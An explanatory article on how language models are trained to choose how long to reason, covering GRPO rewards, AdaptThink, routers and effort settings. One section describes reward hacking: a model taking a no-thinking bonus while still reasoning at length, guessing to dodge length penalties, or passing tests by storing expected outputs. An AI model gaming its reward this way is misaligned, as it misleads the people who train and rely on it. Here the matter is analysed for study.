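# Adaptive reasoning depth in language models: how the choice is trained, why it is unstable, and how it can be gamed

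## Reasoning models and the cost of long reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach well known in 2024 and 2025, and the large commercial models of 2026 still use it. The written reasoning improves accuracy on hard problems, but much of it is unnecessary on easy ones. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of the field, describes long and redundant reasoning even on trivial questions, which researchers call overthinking.

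The proposed solution is adaptive reasoning depth, in which the model, or a program that runs before it, decides for each question whether to answer immediately or reason at length first. Researchers often train this decision with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many of the problems with adaptive reasoning come from how the answers are scored.

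### Tokens, time and money

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. A model produces tokens one at a time, which Microsoft's developer documentation compares to a program loop that runs once per token. Microsoft calculates the total response time as the wait for the first token plus the average gap between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens written. For a long answer, the second part makes up most of the total. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives a similar rule of thumb, that halving the output may roughly halve the wait.

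A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Providers may hide this text from the user, but they charge for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, a single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, all billed as output. The guide advises newcomers to set aside at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined, because if a model reaches its limit while still reasoning, the customer is charged but gets no answer. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were for thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the model of that name. At that price, 30,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $1.20, and a direct answer of 300 tokens would cost a little over one cent.

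Academic experiments mostly use much smaller models with public weights, whose response lengths vary just as widely. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a small existing model on R1's output. Its responses averaged 978 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 12,073 on the 30 olympiad-level problems of AIME 2024, an American competition. The AIME figure is probably too low, because the researchers cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens. When they made the same model skip its reasoning, the averages fell to 280 and 2,190, and accuracy fell on both sets.

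Individual cases can be odd in ways that averages don't show. One GSM8K problem has a car at 70 miles per hour pass another at 60, and asks how far apart they will be after two hours. A larger version of the same model, with 7 billion parameters, used 3,303 tokens to reach the answer of 20 miles. Part of its reasoning considered whether the gap was closing or opening, although the question states that the faster car has already passed the other. After Zhang and colleagues trained that model to skip reasoning where it could, it subtracted 60 from 70, multiplied by two and finished in 222 tokens.

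### How an outcome reward trains a model

Both answers about the cars are correct, so they receive the same score under the most common kind of training reward, an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A program called the answer check computes the score. For a mathematics problem, it compares the number in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, with the known solution, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Researchers call such a reward sparse because nothing in the thousands of tokens before the answer affects the score.

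DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, almost entirely in this way. According to the company's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. The answer check scored all 512 answers, and the trainer then adjusted the model to make the better answers to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that the responses also grew steadily longer. Nobody had asked for length, but longer working got more answers right. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the finished R1 still overthinks simple questions.

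"Better" and "worse" need a definition, and here it comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. Suppose the group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$ (the usual measure of spread):

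$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits how much one step can change the answer's probability, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

In a group of eight answers, six right and two wrong, the mean reward is 6/8, or 0.75. Each right answer is 0.25 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.75 below it. The squared distances add up to 6 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625 = 1.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875, so the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.75/0.433, about −1.73. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so each answer of the rarer kind has an advantage of larger magnitude.

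| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all eight answers are right, each scores 1, which is also the mean. The formula then gives zero divided by zero for every advantage, which in practice is treated as zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the question, however much the answers differ in length. The same happens when all eight are wrong.

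Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that if a model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of eight answers is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, and 66% for one it gets right 95% of the time. Across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO, found that the number of questions with all answers right kept rising during training. Its remedy is to discard unanimous groups and sample more questions until the batch is full. This is a problem for adaptive reasoning, because the questions a model always gets right are the ones it could answer with little reasoning.

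GRPO's division by the standard deviation is disputed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions on which the answers barely vary, but that without it, a rare success on a very hard question counts for less. Bay and Yearick show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole update for a question is proportional to the standard deviation when the update includes the division, and to its square when it doesn't. A question with one right answer in eight therefore gets 66% of the weight of a question with half its answers right under GRPO, and 44% without the division.

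GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In a correct answer of 3,303 tokens, the useful subtraction, the pointless second-guessing and the first token all get equal credit.

### Thinking mode and no-thinking mode

The first token of a response can determine how the rest of it goes. DeepSeek's models write their chain of thought between two special markers, one that opens the reasoning and one that closes it. R1-Zero's training included a format reward for putting the reasoning between these markers, weighted equally with the outcome reward. Models descended from this work start with a strong tendency to reason first on every question.

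Zhang and colleagues describe how the markers produce two modes. In both, the prompt is the question followed by the opening marker. In thinking mode, the model continues with ordinary words such as "Alright", reasons at any length, writes the closing marker and then gives a clean solution. In no-thinking mode, the first token of the response is forced to be the closing marker, so the reasoning section is empty and the model goes straight to the solution. An earlier recipe by Ma and colleagues filled the section with a fake statement that the thinking was finished. Leaving it empty is simpler and has the same effect.

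The first token of the response therefore determines the mode, so a model that learns to choose this token well can choose between the modes without a separate program. Without further training, the models that Zhang and colleagues started from almost never wrote the closing marker first, so they had to be trained to do it.

The no-thinking label means only that the space between the markers is empty. It doesn't limit what comes after them. The 222-token answer about the two cars contains three numbered steps of working, which is reasonable in a solution, but an answer with the same label could also contain three thousand tokens of doubts and retries.

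### Three ways to game the reward, and one failure that needs none

Since an outcome reward is indifferent to length, anyone who wants shorter answers to easy questions has to add something to it. Leaving details aside, the reward for a response then looks like this:

reward = answer check + mode bonus − length term

Few methods use every part of the reward. The mode bonus is extra reward for a correct answer given in no-thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues use a looser version that adds 0.05 to any no-thinking response, right or wrong. The length term lowers the reward as the response gets longer.

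Small additions like these can have large effects under GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, and the four given in no-thinking mode each earn a bonus of 0.05. The mean is now 1.025 and the standard deviation 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. (Zhang and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so their method does not amplify the bonus.) The amplified bonus pushes the model towards brevity on questions it can already answer, as the designer intended, but it pushes equally strongly towards any other behaviour that earns the bonus.

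That second possibility is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the proxy reward, which the training program computes, from the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward, and a proxy is safe only if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, over the full range of possible behaviours, no pair of rewards meets this condition unless one of the two is constant, and a model can learn nothing from a constant reward. So practically any useful reward can be hacked in principle, but only experiments can show whether a given training run leads to hacking.

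*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as "poor" only if the optimised model does worse on the true reward than some base model did before. This test is sensible but too strict for adaptive reasoning. Suppose a model writes the closing marker first, collects the bonus and then reasons exactly as long and as accurately as before. It is no worse than its starting point, yet it has been rewarded for a saving it did not make. This case does count as reward hacking under a looser definition, which is scoring well on the reward through behaviour that its designers did not intend.

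Under that definition, each part of the reward can be gamed in its own way. A model can game the mode bonus by reasoning at length under the no-thinking label, as in the hypothetical case above. It then earns the bonus by moving the marker, without using fewer tokens as the designers intended.

A model that games the length term really does give a short response, but by guessing or skipping steps that a sound answer depends on. The answer check will often catch this, but a guess is sometimes right, and checking only the final number cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a derivation.

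The third target is the answer check itself, which models could game long before training rewarded brevity. A program that stores the expected outputs of a known set of tests will pass them without solving the task. The risk is greater when the check is a trained model. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint explains that the company kept such models out of its reasoning rewards because it had seen them exploited through reward hacking in large training runs. It did use them for general conversation, but limited the rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps for the same reason.

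Mode collapse, in which a model ends up using one mode for every question, can happen without any gaming. For instance, if one mode is rewarded more often early in training, the model may stop trying the other. A model that reasons at length about the two cars and about every olympiad problem, and gets them right, earns its reward as the designers of the answer check intended, but it no longer chooses between modes.

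Collapse and gaming can also occur together. If the no-thinking label earns extra reward and the model can still reason after it, the easiest way to earn that reward is to put the label on every response. A count of modes would then show complete collapse into no-thinking, while token use stayed the same. Gaming can also occur without collapse, when a model divides its responses between the modes in a healthy-looking proportion but reasons at length in both. Counting mode tokens is enough to detect collapse, but detecting gaming requires reading the responses.

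## Who makes the choice: a separate router, the model itself, or the user

Products use three methods to choose how long a model reasons. Some put a separate program, called a router, in front of the models, which reads each question and sends it to a fast model or a slow one. Some use a single model that decides whether to reason before it answers. Others let the user pick an effort setting, such as low or high. Many products combine two of these methods, which makes the methods easy to confuse. Each method has different information available when the choice is made, so each tends to lead to different mistakes.

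### GPT-5's router

The best-known separate router arrived in ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly picks between them. The router bases its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, whether it needs tools, and the user's explicit requests, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals from live use: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

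A router of this kind has to choose before either model has started on the problem, so it can only go by how the request looks. The length of a request can be misleading, for example, because a request to prove a difficult theorem may take one line and a request to correct the spelling in a contract may run to many pages.

The router's training signals also have weaknesses. A user who receives a wrong answer that looks right has no reason to switch models, so the router gets no sign of its mistake. Preferences mix accuracy with tone and speed, and someone who dislikes waiting may prefer the worse answer. Measured correctness avoids both problems, but it requires a way to check the answer, which rarely exists for a business plan or a difficult letter. If most of the measured benefit of reasoning comes from checkable tasks, the router may learn to send open-ended questions to the fast model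 because nobody measured what reasoning would have added. It is unknown whether this happened with GPT-5, since the system card lists the signals but not their weights.

Soon after the launch, some users complained that the routing was opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests towards cheaper models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between the fast and thinking modes.

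Other companies sell routers that choose among models from several developers. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes one that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. Including stakes is sensible because a wrong answer to an easy question can still have serious consequences. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than that of always using Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Practitioners have asked how reliable the stakes score is in a long session with an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps). A message like "yes, go ahead" looks trivial but may authorise something irreversible.

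### Why OpenAI withdrew it

The router increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of these models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Four months later, the company removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, so they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose otherwise. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note, dated December 11, 2025.

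The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, gives several reasons for the rollback. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to respond. Reasoning is also expensive, and free users don't pay for it. The router had also been sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them, which the rollback stopped. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

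These reasons are all compatible with a router that identified hard questions well but drove away people who wanted a quick reply. If people dislike waiting even when the slow answer is better, a router trained on their behaviour will learn to choose the fast model for questions that need the slow one.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that by the time of GPT-5.4, it had become an option in a secondary menu. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI still told users on a help page that Instant might hand a complex request to the Thinking model. *ChatGPT Models Explained*, an independent guide (Leviim, 2026), reports that this switching ended on Plus and Pro on September 14, 2026. OpenAI now tells those subscribers that Instant won't move to a higher level for a complex request, even if they write "think harder", the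 kind of phrase that GPT-5's router looked for.

The system card had also announced a plan to merge the fast and slow models into one. OpenAI did this at least for Plus and Pro users with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it began using for both instant answers and deeper reasoning, but it let users choose between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels for GPT-6.2 as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. The model also depends on the user's subscription. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October, paying users above the Go plan got Sol, while free and Go users got Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

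### One model that decides for itself

A model can also decide for itself whether to reason. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, while the router was still running. Willison's blog post *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes the company's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before responding, GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted how long it thought, and GPT-5.1 Auto routed each question to one or the other. Two decisions could therefore apply to a single question, because Auto might choose Instant, which might then decide to reason anyway.

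Anthropic's version is adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic, Claude assesses the complexity of each request and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question may get a direct reply, while a tricky debugging task will usually get a long chain of thought. Claude can also reason between tool calls, so it can use the results to decide whether to think further, which a router that runs once at the start cannot do. If a search that looked simple returns contradictory documents, Claude can start reasoning then.

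A developer can influence the decision with a plain-language instruction, such as telling Claude to respond directly when in doubt. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing, and recommends changing the effort level first. Its guides describe five effort levels, which guide how readily and how deeply Claude thinks without fixing a number of tokens.

| Effort level | Effect on thinking | Suggested use |
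|---|---|---|
| low | Keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks | Simple tasks where speed and cost matter most |
| medium | Thinks moderately and may skip it on simple questions | Agent tasks that balance speed, cost and quality |
| high | Almost always thinks, and deeply on complex tasks | Complex reasoning and difficult code |
| xhigh | Always thinks deeply, with extended exploration | Agent and coding tasks of more than 30 minutes |
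| max | Always thinks, with no constraint on depth | The deepest reasoning, regardless of cost |

At the two highest effort levels, Claude chooses only how long to reason, and at high it seldom skips reasoning. The choice of whether to think at all arises mainly at low and medium. Anthropic's *Effort* lists high as the default for most models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Adaptive thinking is always on in Fable 5.2, so effort is the developer's main control over the depth of thinking.

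The effort level affects Claude's tool calls and explanations as well as its chain of thought, and at low effort it makes fewer calls and explains less. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and advises customers to test them again instead of carrying over an old setting. A developer who needs a guaranteed limit has to set a separate cap on total output.

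Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trained this behaviour. Its post *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that training taught the model how to behave at each effort level, and that the team watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. The post does not describe the rewards or the training examples. Academic researchers have published more, and many of their methods train the mode token directly.

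A model that chooses for itself can misjudge what it is able to do. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had models read a task description and pick their own effort level before starting. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal, this had no consistent advantage in cost or accuracy over picking levels at random. The result suggests that a model may not be able to tell how hard a problem will be just by looking at it. It applies less directly to adaptive thinking, where the model can change course partway through and the developer has presumably trained it to adjust its effort.

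### What the user knows

The user knows things that a program can't easily find out, such as how serious a mistake would be and how long they are willing to wait. But the user usually doesn't know how hard the question is for the model, and may not find out afterwards, because when a high-effort run succeeds, low effort might have succeeded too. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, a service such as a car repair whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary.

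Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on the same tasks in mathematics, science, terminal work and software engineering. More effort often raised the number of tasks solved, but not reliably. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on the 89 terminal tasks, it solved five that it had missed before and failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each model attempted each of these tasks only once per level, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The extra effort therefore probably neither helped nor hurt on the terminal tasks.

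Higher effort cost more even on tasks the models always solved. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Claude Sonnet 5 cost about three times as much at xhigh as at low on the terminal tasks it always solved. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's guidance that higher effort generally won't inflate usage on simple tasks, although a task that a model always solves isn't necessarily simple. Choosing the lowest setting can also raise the cost. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost more than four times as much because the model rereads the session's growing history at every call.

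In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), by contrast, moving from low to high effort barely changed the average length of reasoning on arithmetic for either model tested. Effort made more difference on logic problems, but still much less than the kind of task did. The paper concludes that the setting works more like an upper limit, while training largely determines how much reasoning each item gets. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier. The tasks may explain much of the disagreement, because a model has little left to do once it has solved a sum, whereas an agent working on a codebase can always run another test.

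Sun and colleagues also tried a policy that doesn't require predicting difficulty. It starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an answer check rejects the result. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. The median saving, after counting the failed first attempts, was 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the software tasks. Part of the gain in tasks solved must come from having two attempts instead of one. The policy also depends on a reliable answer check, so it is least useful for the same open-ended questions that are difficult for a router.

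### How developers train an effort setting

An effort setting is often a line of text in the prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, take a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The same line would have little effect on a model that hadn't been trained to respond to it. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes two main ways to train this response. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example responses of suitable length for each effort setting. In reinforcement learning, the developer puts the setting in the prompt and penalizes length more heavily for lower effort settings.

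The second way needs care, because a fixed penalty per token can discourage the model from working through hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. Solving a grade-school problem in 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. Solving an olympiad problem in 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, so the model would do better to give up at once and get a reward near 0.

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, deals with this by varying the penalty for each token during reinforcement learning according to an effort setting in the prompt. The setting is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* equates low with 0.3, medium with 0.6 and high with 0.9, and notes that a larger value doesn't guarantee that a particular response will be longer or more accurate. The company hasn't published the exact reward formula.

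Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, set the limit relative to the question instead. Their method, Adaptive Effort Control, adds a sentence such as "Let's spend 40% effort" to the prompt and samples 16 responses. If $\ell$ is the length of a response, $\bar{\ell}$ the average length of the correct responses in the group, and $r$ the requested effort as a fraction between 0.2 and 1, the reward is

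$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } \ell < 2.5\, r\, \bar{\ell} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If correct responses to a question average 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2,500 tokens at 100% effort, 1,000 at 40% and 500 at 20%. If they average 10,000 tokens, each limit is ten times as high, so the model isn't penalized just because a problem is hard. The limits also tighten during training, because they depend on the model's current responses, which get shorter.

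Kleinman and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The models ignored the effort sentence at first but followed it by the end of training. They then matched the accuracy of the original models with 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at full effort, the easiest half of the problems took about 20% of the tokens. The user can therefore set the overall level of effort while the model divides the tokens among questions.

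Raschka summarises several other recipes from commercial developers' technical reports. For Kimi K3, Moonshot first estimated a token budget for each problem. On tasks with a simple answer check, a correct response scored 1, a wrong one 0, and any response over the budget −1. A wrong answer within the budget therefore scored better than a correct one over it. This enforced the budget firmly but may also have encouraged guessing. Moonshot trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task. It then combined them by distillation, training one model to imitate their outputs.

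DeepSeek V4 also began as specialist models. DeepSeek trained a direct mode and two thinking modes, each with its own length penalty and context window. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on examples of medium-effort reasoning from one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, then applied length-based rewards to about 2.5% of the prompts in reinforcement learning. It also cut some reasoning traces off at random points and trained the model to answer from what was left, so that it could handle a hard limit on reasoning length.

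A model trained under a tight budget may also lose the ability to use a generous one. To avoid this, Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, in alternating phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget to a problem only once the model was solving it often enough. In a test on a related model, this method cut output by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

Sun and colleagues point out that the published recipes create effort levels largely through rewards that depend on length. These rewards do not ensure that a higher level will solve every problem that a lower level solves, so the losses in Sun and colleagues' experiments are not surprising.

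### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the effort settings of gpt-oss or GPT-5.6. Raschka's educated guess is that it combined example responses with length penalties. The help pages for GPT-6.2 explain which level to pick but not how the levels were created. Claude Fable 5.2's customers know what each level is supposed to do and that the behaviour comes from training, but little else.

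The Chinese developers have been more open, although their reports describe slightly older models. Raschka covers Kimi K3 and Qwen3, but not Kimi K3.1 or Qwen4. Alibaba taught Qwen3 to switch reasoning on and off by fine-tuning it on a mix of examples, some with a full chain of thought and some with an empty one. Qwen3 can also answer from a chain of thought that the software has cut short, which Alibaba reports it never explicitly trained the model to do. It is unclear whether Qwen4 and Kimi K3.1 use the same methods. Raschka describes no recipes from Google, so we can't learn directly from them how Gemini 4 was trained to adjust its reasoning.

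## When longer reasoning is worth its cost

Judging a router or an effort setting requires some standard for how much reasoning a question deserves. The right depth for a question is the least reasoning beyond which the gain in accuracy no longer pays for the tokens. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, turn this idea into a formula. Let $P(n)$ be the probability that a model answers a question correctly with $n$ tokens, and let $c$ be the price of one token as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth. The net value of using $n$ tokens is

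$$U(n) = P(n) - c\,n$$

More reasoning is worthwhile as long as it raises $P(n)$ by more than it costs, and the right depth is where the additional gain equals the additional cost.

Whether longer reasoning is worth its cost depends on how much the user values a correct answer. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so another 1,000 tokens cost four cents. Someone who values a correct answer at $1 should buy them only if they raise the chance of getting it by at least 4 percentage points. If the answer is worth $100, a gain of 0.04 percentage points is enough. The cost should also include the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the mean American wage of $33.54 an hour. On the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, including waiting time raised the average cost at xhigh effort from $1.24 to $4.62. This estimate assumes the user does nothing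 else while waiting, so it is probably too high for many people.

The right depth also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues made two models skip their chain of thought on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.8 points of accuracy and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 9.2. If a chain of thought is worthwhile only when it adds more than 5 points of accuracy, then on average the larger model should answer these questions directly and the smaller one should reason.

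The rule of stopping when the next tokens won't improve the answer enough to justify generating them works only if returns diminish steadily. Suppose a problem needs a 5,000-token derivation and the first 4,000 tokens don't improve the model's guess at all. A model following the rule would not even begin the derivation. It is safer to compare the total value of reasoning properly with the total value of not reasoning, which is the choice between thinking mode and no-thinking mode.

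### The AdaptThink pilot study

AdaptThink, a method Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, trains a model to make this choice. Before designing it, they checked how often thinking was needed on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. The 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem 16 times in each mode, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer.

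Thinking and no-thinking were about equally accurate on Levels 1 to 3, and no-thinking was slightly better on Level 1. Thinking clearly helped only on the hard problems. Even across Levels 1 to 4, it raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. Over the whole set, the model scored 90.2% with thinking and 80.6% without, so most of that gap must come from the upper levels. Answers averaged 3,674 tokens with thinking and 697 without.

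### How a constraint becomes a bonus

Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to use no-thinking mode as often as possible without losing accuracy. Let $N(y)$ be 1 if a response $y$ is in no-thinking mode and 0 if it isn't, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $R_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the accuracy of the starting model on question $x$, which they estimated from 16 answers before training. The aim is then

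$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[N(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ref}}(x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions and responses. Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each response, so they moved the constraint into the objective, with a weight $\lambda$ on any change in accuracy:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[N(y) + \lambda\,(R(y) - R_{\text{ref}}(x))\big]$$

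Dividing by $\lambda$ doesn't change which behaviour scores best. Writing $\delta$ for $1/\lambda$ gives

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,N(y) + R(y) - R_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the advantage of a response, and $\delta$ is the mode bonus. A chain of thought has to raise accuracy by at least $\delta$ to make up for losing this bonus. The usual value of $\delta$ is 0.05, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 20.

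The original constraint ruled out any loss of average accuracy, but the fixed bonus that replaces it accepts a loss of up to $\delta$ on any question. To enforce the constraint, the trainer would have to keep adjusting $\lambda$ during training, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose one value and kept it.

Three example questions show how the bonus works. To keep them simple, thinking mode has the same accuracy as the starting model on each one, so its average advantage is always zero.

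| Question | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Average advantage of no-thinking | Favoured mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 92% | 0.05 + 0.90 − 0.92 = +0.03 | No-thinking |
| Hard but solvable | 20% | 60% | 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.35 | Thinking |
| Beyond the model | 0% | 0% | 0.05 + 0 − 0 = +0.05 | No-thinking |

On the easy question, no-thinking earns a higher average reward because the bonus is larger than the 2-point loss in accuracy. But the advantage is only 0.03, which is small compared with the noise. Training uses eight answers per mode, so one more wrong answer lowers the no-thinking average by 0.125, about four times the advantage. The model can learn the preference only from many such questions.

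The bonus is also the same for every question, however many tokens thinking uses. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 400 extra tokens to gain 2.8 points, or roughly 140 tokens per point. On the olympiad problems of AIME 2024, it used about 8,400 extra tokens to gain 29.3 points, or roughly 290 tokens per point. Thinking therefore gained more points per token on the easier set. A penalty per token could favour thinking on the grade-school problems and not on the olympiad problems, whereas a bonus of 0.05 tends to do the opposite.

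### Forcing half the samples into each mode

A bonus can't reward a response that the model never gives, and at the start of training all 16 sampled answers to a question would have been in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the training program choose the first token. Half of the responses began with the closing marker and half with an ordinary word, and the model wrote the rest. The update corrects for this with importance sampling, which compares the model's own probability for each token with the probability used to sample it, which is 0.5 for either first token.

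The forced split continues throughout training. If the model became more likely to use one mode early on, it would still receive new examples of the other, and training could shift it toward the other mode if that mode improved. After training, the model generates the first token itself.

When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO without the forced split, the model never learned to skip thinking. Its average response on MATH500 first shrank to about 3,500 tokens, as it stopped writing answers that hit the length limit, and then grew again. With the forced split, the average fell below 2,000 tokens.

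### What AdaptThink achieved

The training data consisted of 40,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the original models, which always think, with the versions that AdaptThink trained.

| Model and test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | No-thinking share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 83.1% | 978 | 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 4,887 | 1,782 | 76.8% |
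| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 31.0% | 12,073 | 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 682 | 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 55.6% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3% |

On average across the three sets, the smaller model's responses became 53.0% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points, while the larger model's responses became 40.1% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Both models used thinking more often on the harder sets, though some of their no-thinking answers still contained reasoning.

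Good choices between modes don't explain all of this improvement. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on 99.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 91.0%, against 85.1% for the original model in no-thinking mode, so training must have improved the direct answers. Some of the accuracy gain would probably come from any further reinforcement learning on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with a simple length penalty that left it thinking on every question, and its accuracy rose by 2.0 points, nearly as much as with AdaptThink. Its token use fell by 25.3%, much less than with AdaptThink.

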